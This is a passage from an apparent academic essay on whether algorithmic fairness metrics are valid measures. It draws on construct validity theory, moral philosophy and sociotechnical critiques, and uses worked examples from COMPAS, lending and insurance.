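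As for consequences, districts have used value-added scores to distribute resources and decide who keeps a job, often with no means of appeal. Some schools manipulated their scores, and teachers narrowed their lessons to what the tests covered. These responses make the measure worse, because pupils' scores can then rise without better teaching.

Wallach and colleagues say that deciding how much evidence is enough is one of the trickiest parts of validation, and they offer no threshold. They ask for more evidence when the stakes are high, and for a new check whenever someone uses an instrument in a new setting.

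### The origins of construct validity

These tests grew out of a practical problem in American psychology. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Its main innovation was the idea of construct validity, which two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). An employer can validate a hiring test by comparing scores with later job performance. Nobody can validate an anxiety test this way, because no single observation shows definitively how anxious someone is, and even a psychiatrist's rating is fallible.

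Cronbach and Meehl proposed placing the construct in a *nomological network*, a system of laws that connect constructs with each other and with things people can observe. Researchers use the network to make predictions, then check them. In their example, a test might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of their tenseness, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If the test measured academic ambition instead, its scores should also correlate with social class and career aims, but they hardly do. The argument that the test measures anxiety rests on the whole pattern of strong and weak correlations.

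Researchers can sometimes put rough bounds on validity. Suppose a test meant to measure creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the researcher has defined as separate from creativity. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that takes some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36%. The relevant share then seems to lie between 36% and 84%. Fairness researchers rarely report anything comparable for their metrics.

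Samuel Messick later combined the different kinds of validity into one overall judgment, most fully in a 1989 book chapter. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), a shorter statement of the theory, describes two ways a measure can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct (*construct underrepresentation*) or pick up something else (*construct-irrelevant variance*). For example, a mathematics exam in needlessly difficult English also measures reading ability, so poor readers get marks that are too low for what they know. Messick considered such irrelevant difficulty a major source of bias and unfairness in testing. This is probably the most direct link between validity and fairness, since fixing the measure also removes an injustice.

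Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", the broader construct that the American mathematics teachers' council adopted in its standards. Whether an exam question that requires this skill contaminates a measure or belongs in it can therefore depend on how the construct is defined.

### Disputes about values in mathematical form

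Jacobs and Wallach find that parity metrics cover only part of fairness. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom they cite, describes four understandings of equal opportunity, and they think parity formulas could capture one or two of them at most. Many accounts of fairness also depend on an idea of justice, such as just procedures or the repair of historical wrongs, which a comparison of rates leaves out.

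Their central claim is that recent disputes over fairness definitions are about which thing to measure, even though they look like disputes about how to measure one thing. Choosing what to measure is a question of values, and they want people to argue about it openly.

Cronbach and Meehl described the same difficulty decades earlier. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it isn't. Psychologists can validate a test publicly only if its users accept roughly the same theory of the construct. This suggests a way to check Jacobs and Wallach's claim. If two sides would still disagree after settling every fact and calculation, their dispute is about values.

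The COMPAS dispute passes this check, since both sides' main figures could be correct. Much of the argument between individual and group fairness passes it too. Jacobs and Wallach take that argument to be about how much individual experiences should matter. Individual fairness needs a scale of how similar people are. Dwork and colleagues suggested using the best approximation "as agreed upon by society", but people may never agree on one. Another group of researchers assumed that there is an accurate way to derive a person's "true quality" for a task from their recorded features. Jacobs and Wallach object that quality is a contested construct, so the hardest choice, what counts as quality, has to be made before anyone writes a formula.

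Other disputes do have factual answers. Correcting the processing error in ProPublica's data required no theory of justice. People who agree on the goal can also settle whether equal lending rates would help a group by studying the bank's costs and data, as Liu and colleagues did.

Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a false positive rate can fall just because the police arrest more low-risk people. This objection is harder to classify as technical or as a matter of values. Somebody who cares about the burden on innocent defendants can accept it and conclude that the false positive rate measures that burden poorly. In the table's terms, the rate has a problem with discriminant validity, because it also reflects who ended up in the data. That part of the dispute is technical, but whether a court should accept unequal burdens to apply the same cut-off to everybody is a question of values.

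Demographic labels raise both a technical question, whether labels guessed from other data are accurate, and a nontechnical one, which categories to use. A group metric requires the auditor to know each person's race or gender, and these are contested constructs too. Jacobs and Wallach prefer people's own reports and warn against guessing.

The claim therefore holds for the best-known disputes about which criterion to adopt. It is weaker for disputes about whether a given metric does what its supporters want. Developers could also misuse it to dismiss a technical criticism as a difference in values. Jacobs and Wallach partly allow for this by saying that values also affect technical choices.

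### Whether the thing measured must exist

Some psychologists think this approach demands the wrong kind of evidence. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler test, in which a measure is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer qualifies because heat makes the liquid expand. On this view, researchers should study how the attribute produces the score, not how the attribute correlates with others.

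Fairness fits awkwardly with the idea that a construct causes its measurements. A gap in false positive rates has causes, including base rates, the choice of cut-off and the quality of the records, but it is hard to identify the system's unfairness as a further cause. People who disagree about what fairness is would also disagree about what to look for.

One reply is that a measure can be valid even if what it measures does not exist. In *Measuring the Nonexistent*, Zhao (2023) gives the example of a company that surveys customer satisfaction before changing a service, and can find out whether the survey is useful without a theory of what satisfaction is. Zhao also describes the late nineteenth-century campaign for American wives to have a share of household property, which depended on whether housework counted as a contribution of labour. In Zhao's view, those who had left housework out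 had not miscounted, but the decision to include it was not arbitrary, and it changed what people understood labour to be.

On Zhao's view, a claim of validity applies only to a stated interpretation and use, and gives little information about the world beyond them. The main American standards for psychological and educational testing already limit validity claims in this way, and since 2014 have described the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. Under that rule, a vendor could not advertise a hiring tool as validated for fairness. It could say only that the evidence supports a particular reading of a particular number for a particular purpose, which would be an improvement. However, usefulness can't settle which fairness metric is valid when the parties to a dispute disagree about the goal, as they often do. The company in Zhao's example, by contrast, knows that it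 wants loyal customers and more profit.

Another reply is to accept that fairness fails the strict test but keep the rest of Jacobs and Wallach's programme. A claimant's monthly income exists, and it causes deposits in a bank account. Universal Credit went wrong somewhere between the income and the record, which is where Borsboom and colleagues would tell a researcher to look. A teacher's effectiveness is a less clear case, but it could plausibly cause pupils to learn more. The strict test would therefore rule out only the claim to have measured fairness itself, and much of the programme would remain, including the parts that catch faulty data.

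### Whether consequences belong to validity

Jacobs and Wallach list consequential validity as a separate type of validity, and say that nobody should use a measurement where its effects would compromise values they want to uphold. One objection is that a measurement can be accurate and still do harm. Someone who calls it invalid because of the harm confuses whether it is accurate with whether it is harmful, and may be tempted to reject any accurate figure with unwelcome implications.

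Messick, whom they credit with the idea, took a narrower position and did not want consequences treated as a separate type of validity. For Messick, harm counts against validity only if it results from a fault in the measure, which either leaves out something relevant or includes something irrelevant. Suppose pupils from badly funded schools do poorly in a mathematics exam. The exam is at fault if convoluted wording caused the low marks, but if nobody taught those pupils the material, the marks may be valid and the injustice is a problem for social policy. By this rule, the benefits that Universal Credit claimants lost count against the validity of the income figure, because an error in the figure caused the loss. Messick also held that adjusting scores to help minority groups, as the US employment service once did, distorts their meaning even when the social purpose is deliberate.

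When specialists complained that values overburden the concept of validity, Messick answered that values had always been part of it. Calling a test a measure of "intelligence" or "competence" already implies that high scores are good.

Zhao discusses a case from the education researcher Lorrie Shepard that shows why it is difficult to leave consequences out altogether. Students who plan to study medicine may drop humanities courses for science courses to do better on the Medical College Admission Test. The test could then become worse at identifying who will succeed, even though its questions are the same. Either its validity has changed with the students' behaviour, or it was never as valid as it seemed. Shepard concludes that validity depends on how people use a test.

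Messick's rule still seems the better one for fairness because it separates whether the number is right from whether we should act on it, and a regulator needs answers to both questions. The risk is that a developer will answer the first and forget the second.

### The problem of finding a valid comparator

Checking convergent validity requires a second measure that has itself been validated. If the two disagree, that does not show which is wrong, as Cronbach and Meehl accepted. Agreement can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS to correlate with other risk tools that rely on arrests, since all would share the same flaw. Correlations between AI benchmarks raise similar doubts.

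Cronbach and Meehl answered with the history of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. The thermometer then proved better than touch. Different observers got the same readings, melting points of the same material hardly varied, and physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, nobody would have used touch to check a thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl argued that intelligence tests followed a similar path. Psychologists first valued the tests for agreeing with teachers' opinions, but by 1955, if teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists had reason to ask what had misled the teachers.

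The thermometer displaced touch because its readings were more consistent and revealed regularities that touch had missed. A defender of value-added models could liken the judgment of Sarah Wysocki's principal to the sense of touch, but a method that rates the same teacher 6 and then 96 has no such record to set against the principal's reviews.

It is even harder to see how this could work for fairness metrics. Error-rate balance and predictive parity conflict for arithmetic reasons, so the conflict is not evidence that either is a bad measure. Researchers could start from people's judgments of what is fair, as physicists measuring temperature started from touch. But to justify trusting a metric over those judgments, they would need a regularity comparable to a stable melting point, and no one has found one.

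### Reflective and formative measures

One possible way out is to drop the assumption that fairness causes the numbers. Social scientists distinguish two relationships between a construct and its *indicators*, the things researchers actually record. In a *reflective* model, the construct causes the indicators, as reading ability causes correct answers in a verbal test. In a *formative* model, the indicators make up the construct, as income, education and occupation make up socioeconomic status:

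Reflective: xₖ = λₖc + εₖ

Formative: c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K

Each x is an indicator and c is the construct. In the reflective model, λₖ is how strongly the construct affects indicator k. In the formative model, the w's are weights. In 1991, Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox set out the consequences of this difference. Reflective indicators should generally correlate, because they have a common cause, and a researcher can often drop one without much loss. Formative indicators need not correlate, and dropping one changes the construct.

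The first section's score for demeaning text, a plain sum of linguistic patterns, can be read as formative. A fairness score could also be formative. An auditor might build one by combining the gap in false positive rates, the gap in approval rates and the share of rejected applicants who received no explanation. No hidden property has to cause these figures, which avoids the objection from Borsboom and colleagues. The figures also do not have to agree, so the lack of convergence between metrics is no longer a defect.

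Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, argues for abandoning formative measurement, and Larroulet Philippi (2026), in *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, reviews the reasons. The indicators alone cannot determine their weights, so a researcher must either assign them by convention or choose the ones that best predict some outcome. If one study weights the parts of socioeconomic status to predict life expectancy and another weights them to predict happiness, both will report "status" but may mean different things. Edwards also compares a formative construct to a survey question that asks about two things at once and allows only one answer. For example, the two main components of total cholesterol affect heart disease differently, so the effect of lowering the total depends on which component falls.

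Larroulet Philippi defends some formative constructs as summaries made for one purpose. A biologist could score how well adapted an animal is by weighting its traits according to how well they predict survival. The weights would rightly change if the biologist switched to predicting reproduction, because that is a different question. Such a score can be useful for prediction even if it doesn't cause anything. VanderWeele (2020), in *Causal inference and constructed measures*, goes further by proposing a causal reading, for both models, of associations between constructed measures and outcomes.

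For fairness, somebody would have to choose the outcome used to set the weights. It could be fewer complaints, greater public trust or smaller gaps in wealth, and each implies a different view of what fairness is for. Larroulet Philippi doubts that the approach works even for socioeconomic status, because no outcome stands out as the right one. The same seems true of fairness. The formative model does not need a hidden cause, but people who disagree about values will still disagree about the weights.

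Researchers also cannot rely on the data to identify which kind of construct they have. Brauer, Day and Graham (2026) argue in *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct* that reflective constructs, formative constructs and fictions can all produce a good statistical fit and significant predictions. They applied increasingly strict tests to survey data on self-control from 30 countries, including whether supposedly interchangeable questions picked out the same individuals. The results ruled out a single trait behind the answers, but could not show whether self-control was a formative construct or a fiction. A fairness index could likewise fit its data well and predict users' complaints without measuring any one thing.

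## The view that moral theory must come before the metric

If a fairness index can fit its data and predict complaints without measuring any one thing, then good statistics aren't enough to show that it measures fairness. Several philosophers think researchers also need a moral theory, an account of what fairness is and why it matters. Correlations show how the index relates to other measures, but researchers need some idea of what fairness requires to judge whether a measure of fairness should have those relationships. Jacobs and Wallach ask analysts to state which meaning of a contested word they are using, and the philosophers also want analysts to defend that meaning. Much of their argument comes from the study of well-being, which also has several rival definitions.

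### Findings that depend on values

Suppose researchers find that long commutes lower people's well-being. The finding rests on both data and a judgment about what makes a life go well. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls such findings *mixed claims*. A claim is mixed if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. "Retraining the model made it fairer" is also a mixed claim, because defining "fairer" requires a judgment about what fairness is.

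Some psychologists define well-being as having more positive than negative emotions, others as being satisfied with one's life, and others as functioning well. The choice of definition can change the findings. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. A government asking whether economic growth makes its citizens better off could therefore get opposite answers from two respectable measures.

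The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep such value judgments out of science. Scientists could make only conditional claims, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then a high income improves it", and leave others to decide whether well-being is life satisfaction. Alexandrova objects that somebody must still choose which definitions to study, since nobody could study them all. Value judgments also arise during the research, for example when psychologists decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. Scientists also learn about values from facts; developmental psychologists believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what life in institutions does to orphans.

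Alexandrova sees two main dangers in mixed claims. Scientists may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may not notice that they have made a value judgment at all. Three rules are meant to prevent this:

1. State the value assumptions behind the measure.
2. Check whether the finding holds under rival assumptions.
3. If it doesn't, have the people concerned, including experts and those affected, deliberate about which assumptions to use.

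The second rule could help fairness auditors avoid a lot of argument. Suppose a bank's software approves fewer women than men, wrongly refuses a larger share of the women who would repay, and gives women scores that understate their chances of repaying. An auditor can call the software unfair to women without deciding which of these facts matters most. The charge of racial bias against COMPAS is harder to settle under this rule, because it depends on whether fairness requires equal error rates or equally reliable predictions.

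### Whether validation neglects theory

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) accept that construct validation is sound in principle. Researchers start with an idea of the construct, build a questionnaire, and adjust both until they fit each other and whatever else is known. But Alexandrova and Haybron argue that in practice, well-being researchers avoid the theory and rely on correlations.

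One of their examples is PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire that asks people how far 20 words describe their feelings. The list includes "alert" and "attentive" but not joy, sadness, anxiety or stress. Its developers started with a long list of English mood words and shortened it with factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together. A word could stay on the list because it had distinctive correlations, whether or not the feeling mattered much in anyone's life.

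Their other example is the choice between asking people about life satisfaction and asking about mood. Some researchers prefer life satisfaction because it correlates more strongly with income and good government, but mood correlates more strongly with being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Both patterns are plausible for a measure of well-being, so a researcher could declare both measures valid. To decide which is better, the researcher needs a view about whether money or friendship matters more to how well a life goes.

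Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to also check *normative validity*, which is whether a measure reflects what is important about the construct. At a minimum, it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being treats what it measures as important. They do not try to establish how common the problem is, and their two well-known scales are weak evidence about the whole field. But the two scales show that a measure can pass the usual tests while leaving out things that most people would want in it.

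In *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, Lange and Grünbaum (2023) raise a difficulty for anyone who wants theory and validation to support each other. They are replying to Alexandrova's 2017 argument that construct validation, done properly, can answer sceptics who doubt that anyone can measure well-being. Lange and Grünbaum say this works only if researchers let data change the theory. Suppose a theory holds that students' well-being consists in developing their talents, and predicts that students who do so will be less prone to depression. If those students are just as prone to it, construct validation gives researchers reason to revise the questionnaire or the theory. Many moral philosophers would refuse to revise the theory. They could say that well-being is still the development of one's talents, and that the survey has shown it does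 not protect people from depression.

Philosophers who let survey data revise the theory may seem to neglect the question of what is worth wanting, but those who don't allow this will have no scientific answer to the sceptics. Lange and Grünbaum ask researchers to say which position they hold, without choosing one themselves.

The problem seems a little easier for fairness, because data can often count against a metric without counting against the theory behind it. Liu and colleagues showed that equal lending rates can lower the average credit score of the group they are meant to help. Someone who favoured equal lending rates out of concern for that group then has a reason to drop the metric, but not to stop caring about the group. This works only if it is clear how the metric follows from the theory.

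### From a concept to a metric

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, describe such a path in two steps. They distinguish a *concept*, such as justice, from a *conception*, a specific interpretation of it, such as retributive justice. These roughly match the background concept and the systematised concept in the four-level scheme. They add a way to justify moving from the concept to the conception.

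The first step is to ask what the concept is for. They suggest that the most important purpose of fairness is to guide how people treat each other, in a way that promotes social harmony and trust. The best conception is the one that serves this purpose best in a given setting. A court might need consistent procedures, while a hospital might need equal access to treatment. The purpose must be one the concept ought to serve, which may not be the one it serves now. For example, a society might use talk of justice mainly to punish an unpopular minority, and nobody should design a metric to serve that purpose.

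The second step is to identify what matters under the conception, break it down into things that can be measured, and justify the inclusion and weight of each one.

Their main example comes from earlier work by Buijsman and uses John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls held that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if people have a fair chance to reach the positions that carry the advantages, and if the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. To apply this to a bank's lending software, an analyst looks for the metric that most closely tracks the financial position of the worst-off group. A false positive here is a loan to somebody who cannot repay it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations by Liu and colleagues as showing that false positives harm applicants far more than any other outcome. They conclude that the bank should equalise false positive rates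 across groups, and ideally keep them low.

The same theory can lead to different metrics in different settings. In medical diagnosis, the worst error may be a false negative, which leaves a sick person untreated. In hiring, Rawls's demand for fair opportunity takes priority over benefit to the worst off, so the analyst needs a causal measure of whether an applicant's social background affected the decision. Even that may not be enough, because most people would also want the procedure to consider merit, which a hiring lottery would ignore even though it would achieve demographic parity.

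The lending example has weak points in both steps. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that the earlier work gives no defence of Rawls's conception beyond its influence on current debates. The second step replaces concern for how well off the worst-off group is with a test of whether the groups are equal. Suppose one bank has a false positive rate of 20% for the poorer group and 10% for the richer one, while another bank has 30% for both. If nothing else differs, poorer borrowers do better at the first bank, but only the second satisfies the metric. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think equal rates will very probably serve the worst-off group best, and say that if they don't, the analyst should maximise that group's financial position directly. That would be closer to Rawls, and it suggests that the fairness metric is a proxy for the group's financial position.

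The evidence from the simulations is also weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues tested demographic parity and equality of opportunity, but not equal false positive rates. False positives appeared harmful partly because the model included harm from defaults but not from refusals.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use work on insurance by Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi to show that different conceptions of fairness lead to different metrics. Suppose two equally large groups of drivers have average claims of £400 and £600 a year. Under *risk solidarity*, everybody shares all the risks and pays £500. Under *chance solidarity*, people share costs only with others who face a similar risk, so the first group pays £400 and the second £600. Risk solidarity supports equal premiums, while chance solidarity supports a form of predictive parity, in which people who pay the same premium have the same expected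 claims whatever their group. Baumann and Loi apply chance solidarity to most insurance, including car insurance. But Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that the least advantaged may be better off if others subsidise their risks, in which case Rawls's theory would favour a different answer. They expect such disagreements to remain difficult, and recommend that auditors at least disclose which conception they used and why.

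### Fair equality of chances in generative AI

Chatbots mostly produce text instead of approving or refusing people, so it is harder to say who has received what. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, address this with a principle from political philosophy called *fair equality of chances*. Whoever designs a measure must specify three things: the harm or benefit at stake, the *morally arbitrary* factors that should make no difference to it, and the *morally decisive* factors that can justify a difference, such as need, rights or merit. A system is fair if

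F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for every value of d and any two groups s and s′. Here b is the harm or benefit, s and s′ are groups defined by arbitrary factors, d stands for the decisive factors, and F is the distribution of b. People who are alike in the ways that matter must face the same spread of outcomes, whichever group they belong to.

Truong and colleagues use the principle to examine three measures of stereotyping. One of them, Psycholinguistic Norms, scores the words in a text for emotions such as joy, anger and fear, using ratings by psychologists. Suppose a chatbot writes one story about a janitor's day and another about an office worker's. The janitor is miserable and exhausted, and the office worker is relaxed and confident. The measure gives the janitor's story a worse score, which an evaluator could report as bias.

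Breaking the measure into its three parts shows that it treats occupation as morally arbitrary, along with race, gender and religion, and has no morally decisive factors, so any difference between occupations looks unfair. But janitors may work longer hours for less pay, and a story that reflects this is not obviously a stereotype. Truong and colleagues recommend comparing texts that differ only in a morally arbitrary factor, such as two stories about janitors of different races. They also point out that none of the three measures sets a threshold for how large a difference is acceptable.

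They say plainly that the framework does not settle which factors belong in which category. How much depends on that is clear if we apply the formula to the hypothetical risk tool from the section on formal criteria, with b as being flagged and s as group A or B:

| Morally decisive factor (d) | What the formula then requires | Does the tool pass? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Demographic parity | No: it flags 50% of group A and 30% of group B |
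| Whether the person is in fact arrested again | Error-rate balance | No: the false positive rates are 30% and 12.9% |
| The person's estimated risk | The same decision for people with the same estimated risk | Yes, if it uses one cut-off for everybody |

ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS fits the second row, and the rule that Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer fits the third. Both sides could accept fair equality of chances and still disagree about whether a defendant's treatment should depend on what they will do or on what a court can reasonably predict, but that question is easier to discuss than a pair of error rates.

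### A fair prediction that fails ten criteria

Philosophers can also test a fairness criterion by looking for a case that is clearly fair but violates it. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, constructs one with coins. Each person receives a random biased coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or room B. An algorithm uses each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

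Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
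| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, error-rate balance and predictive parity. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden examines, it satisfies only calibration. Unlike in the impossibility theorems, the base rates are equal, but the errors still differ, again because of infra-marginality. The coins in room A are mostly far from 0.5 and so easier to predict, while those in room B are all close to it.

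Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for a fair prediction. The example leaves open whether calibration is necessary. Hedden argues for calibration separately, on the grounds that the same score should be equally strong evidence whichever group a person belongs to. Violating the other criteria can still be a warning sign, for example that an algorithm relies on race. The conclusion applies only to predictions, so a court could still act unfairly on a fair score.

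The rooms in Hedden's example have no history of oppression, and being in one does not affect how a coin lands. Hedden accepts that the example is unrealistic but replies that one fair case is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) agree, but only for predictions based on a person's own data. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas the developers of COMPAS had to use data on many other defendants because they could not release the same defendant repeatedly and count the arrests.

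Viganò and colleagues think it matters morally whether a prediction about someone relies on that person's own data or on other people's. An insurer could set a driver's premium from that driver's own accidents, or from the accidents of other people of the same age and gender. In the second case, the driver pays for what others did. Many philosophers hold that we should treat people as individuals unless there is a good enough reason not to, such as saving a life. Viganò and colleagues suggest that predictions from other people's data therefore need a justification, which may succeed only if the harm from errors is proportionate across groups. A criterion such as error-rate balance could then be necessary after all, though they do not say which one.

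The reply shows that Hedden's coins leave a possibility open, but it has less force against another version of his argument. In that version, Hedden takes any calibrated algorithm that predicts something like reoffending, possibly one trained on other people's data, and again assigns people to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms. Even if it was wrong to judge these people by data about others, nobody was wronged in that way because of their room. Viganò and colleagues would need to explain why unequal error rates become unfair when the groups are races instead of rooms. The obvious explanations are history and social disadvantage, but these have little to do with whose data the algorithm used.

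### Consistency between the idea and the formula

People who disagree about fairness can still ask whether a metric matches the idea of fairness its designers say they hold. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) require this match in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* and call the requirement *consistent conceptualization*. They study groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as older women from one ethnic minority. Three yes-or-no characteristics, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 such groups, many of which will contain very few people.

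Most fairness metrics express an idea of equality. If m(G) is how well a model performs for group G, and m(·) is how well it performs overall, they require that

|m(G) − m(·)| < ε for every group G

where ε is a small permitted gap. With tiny groups, a gap may be due to chance, so some researchers have relaxed the rule. One proposal calls a system fair if the expected number of people who face discrimination beyond a set level stays below a chosen share of the population. If the share is 1% of 10,000 people, up to 99 of them could face severe discrimination. Himmelreich and colleagues reject this metric as inconsistent, because it starts from equality and then makes an exception for a small number of people.

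Himmelreich and colleagues recommend considering other ideas of fairness, such as giving priority to people in greater need, or *sufficiency*, which requires that everyone has enough, even if some have more. A sufficiency metric might require a model to be at least 70% accurate for every group. For small groups, the auditor must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a model is right about 20 of the 25 people in a group, or 80%. By the statistical test they describe, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 67% and 93%. Because that range includes 70%, an auditor who presumes that the model is fair would pass it, while one who presumes that it is unfair would fail it. With 1,000 people and the same accuracy, the range would be about 78% to 82%, and both auditors would pass it.

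The consistency requirement can rule out a metric even when people disagree about what justice requires. But it gives no basis for choosing between equality, priority and sufficiency, since a designer could express any of them consistently.

### Whether moral theory settles the choice

Moral theories conflict too, so putting theory first may only move the disagreement from the metrics to the theories. The examples mostly support this. Fair equality of chances can support three different criteria for the same risk tool, and two ideas of solidarity lead to different insurance premiums. Asking what fairness is for doesn't remove the problem, because people can dispute that too. A civil rights lawyer might say that its main purpose is to correct injustice, even if that reduces social harmony. Theory also seems to help least when plausible theories disagree about a system, because an auditor then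 has to choose between them and has no agreed way to do so. The auditor can avoid that choice if every plausible theory condemns the system.

Moving the disagreement to moral theory still has some value. Few borrowers have a view on false positive rates, but many could say whether a bank should care most about its poorest customers. Stating the theory also makes it possible to find mistakes in the reasoning that follows, such as inferring equal rates from a concern for the welfare of the worst off. The theory therefore has to be stated and defended at some point, but not necessarily first. An auditor can start with a metric, work back to the theory it assumes, and revise either one, as Truong and colleagues did with existing measures of stereotyping.

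LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on Benchmarking AI Ethics* (2022) that it is impossible to develop a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring answers as right or wrong. If there are no agreed answers to the moral questions, a system's score will partly reflect the moral views of whoever wrote the test. Fairness scores can also miss the main ethical problem. Truong and colleagues give the example of software that generates sexually explicit images of individuals, which would be wrong even if it treated every group alike.

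This is a strong objection to any single score for ethics, but a weaker one to a test that covers one stated conception of fairness. The test's designers could say what counts as a right answer under that conception, and others could check whether they had applied it correctly. A bank could use such a test to check whether its loans help the worst-off borrowers, as Rawls would want. Another bank that rejected Rawls's theory could accept the same figures but deny that they measured fairness.

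## The view that a metric cannot capture fairness

Some critics deny that a bank's metric measures fairness, even when the bank has stated its idea of fairness, defended it and measured it correctly. They object that the metric describes the bank's software, while fairness depends on the people and institutions that use the software. Several of these critics are computer scientists who have worked on fairness metrics.

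### Five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of social systems, such as courts and workplaces, and that attributing it to software alone is a category error. The paper describes five traps that researchers fall into when they leave out the social setting.

The *framing trap* is to analyse only part of the system. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 30% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow every recommendation for the first group but release half of the people flagged in the second, the courts will detain 30% of the first group and 15% of the second. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites research by Megan Stevenson that found something similar in Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than black defendants when courts introduced risk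 scores. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this disparity, which arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones.

The *portability trap* is reusing a solution where its assumptions don't hold. Selbst and colleagues cite a well-regarded method for putting a "fair wrapper" around any classifier, regardless of its purpose. But a false positive means little more than an extra interview for an employer screening CVs, while in court it can keep somebody in jail.

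The *formalism trap* is to mistake a formula for the whole meaning of a concept. Computer scientists have turned the "80% rule", a guideline that US regulators use to compare groups' selection rates, into a definition of disparate impact. In law, the rule is only a first step, after which the employer can argue that its test is necessary for the job. Whether a firing is legal also depends on the reason for it. An employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, but may be free to fire the same person for another reason. A metric that records only who lost their job can't distinguish the illegal firing from the legal one.

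The *ripple effect trap* means overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. Judges sentence offenders for at least seven recognised reasons, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score is mainly relevant to one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets, and using it might lead judges to give that reason more weight. Selbst and colleagues present this as a possibility, not a finding.

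The *solutionism trap* is to assume that the solution to a problem must involve technology. A county that wants to jail fewer people before trial could commission a fairer risk tool. It could also release people accused of non-violent crimes by default, and then it would not need to score them.

Not all of these traps are arguments against measurement. The framing trap is partly a reason to measure more, since a court can count the people its judges actually detain. Selbst and colleagues think even the formalism trap does not necessarily require rejecting mathematical definitions.

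### A perfect tool in an unequal society

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that even a perfectly accurate risk tool can perpetuate injustice. In the hypothetical example from the section on formal criteria, 50% of group A and 30% of group B are arrested again. A tool that predicted these arrests without error would satisfy error-rate balance, predictive parity and calibration at once. But a court that detained everyone the tool flagged would still jail 50% of group A and only 30% of group B. Green argues that black Americans' higher risk of offending results from past and present discrimination. If so, a court that relied on the tool would punish people for conditions that others imposed on them.

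Green calls the usual approach *formal*, because people who use it check only whether a decision applies the same standard to everybody. In a *substantive* approach, they also check whether social hierarchies produced the differences between groups, and whether the decision makes those hierarchies worse. If neither is true, Green accepts the ordinary metrics. Otherwise, Green thinks reformers should decide what needs to change before they ask whether an algorithm could help.

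Some reforms reduce the differences before anyone makes a decision. Better access to education, welfare and housing can lower crime in disadvantaged communities. Others reduce the harm of being judged high-risk. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms can play a smaller part in such reforms, for example by helping states clear old criminal records.

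Green presents this as an escape from the impossibility results. The theorems still apply as long as base rates differ, but the conflict matters less if a high score leads to help with housing rather than jail. But a judge who must rule on a defendant tomorrow cannot wait for social reform and still needs some standard for interpreting the score. Green's argument is a stronger objection to adopting a tool because it passed a fairness test than to using such tests at all.

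### Who decides what counts as merit

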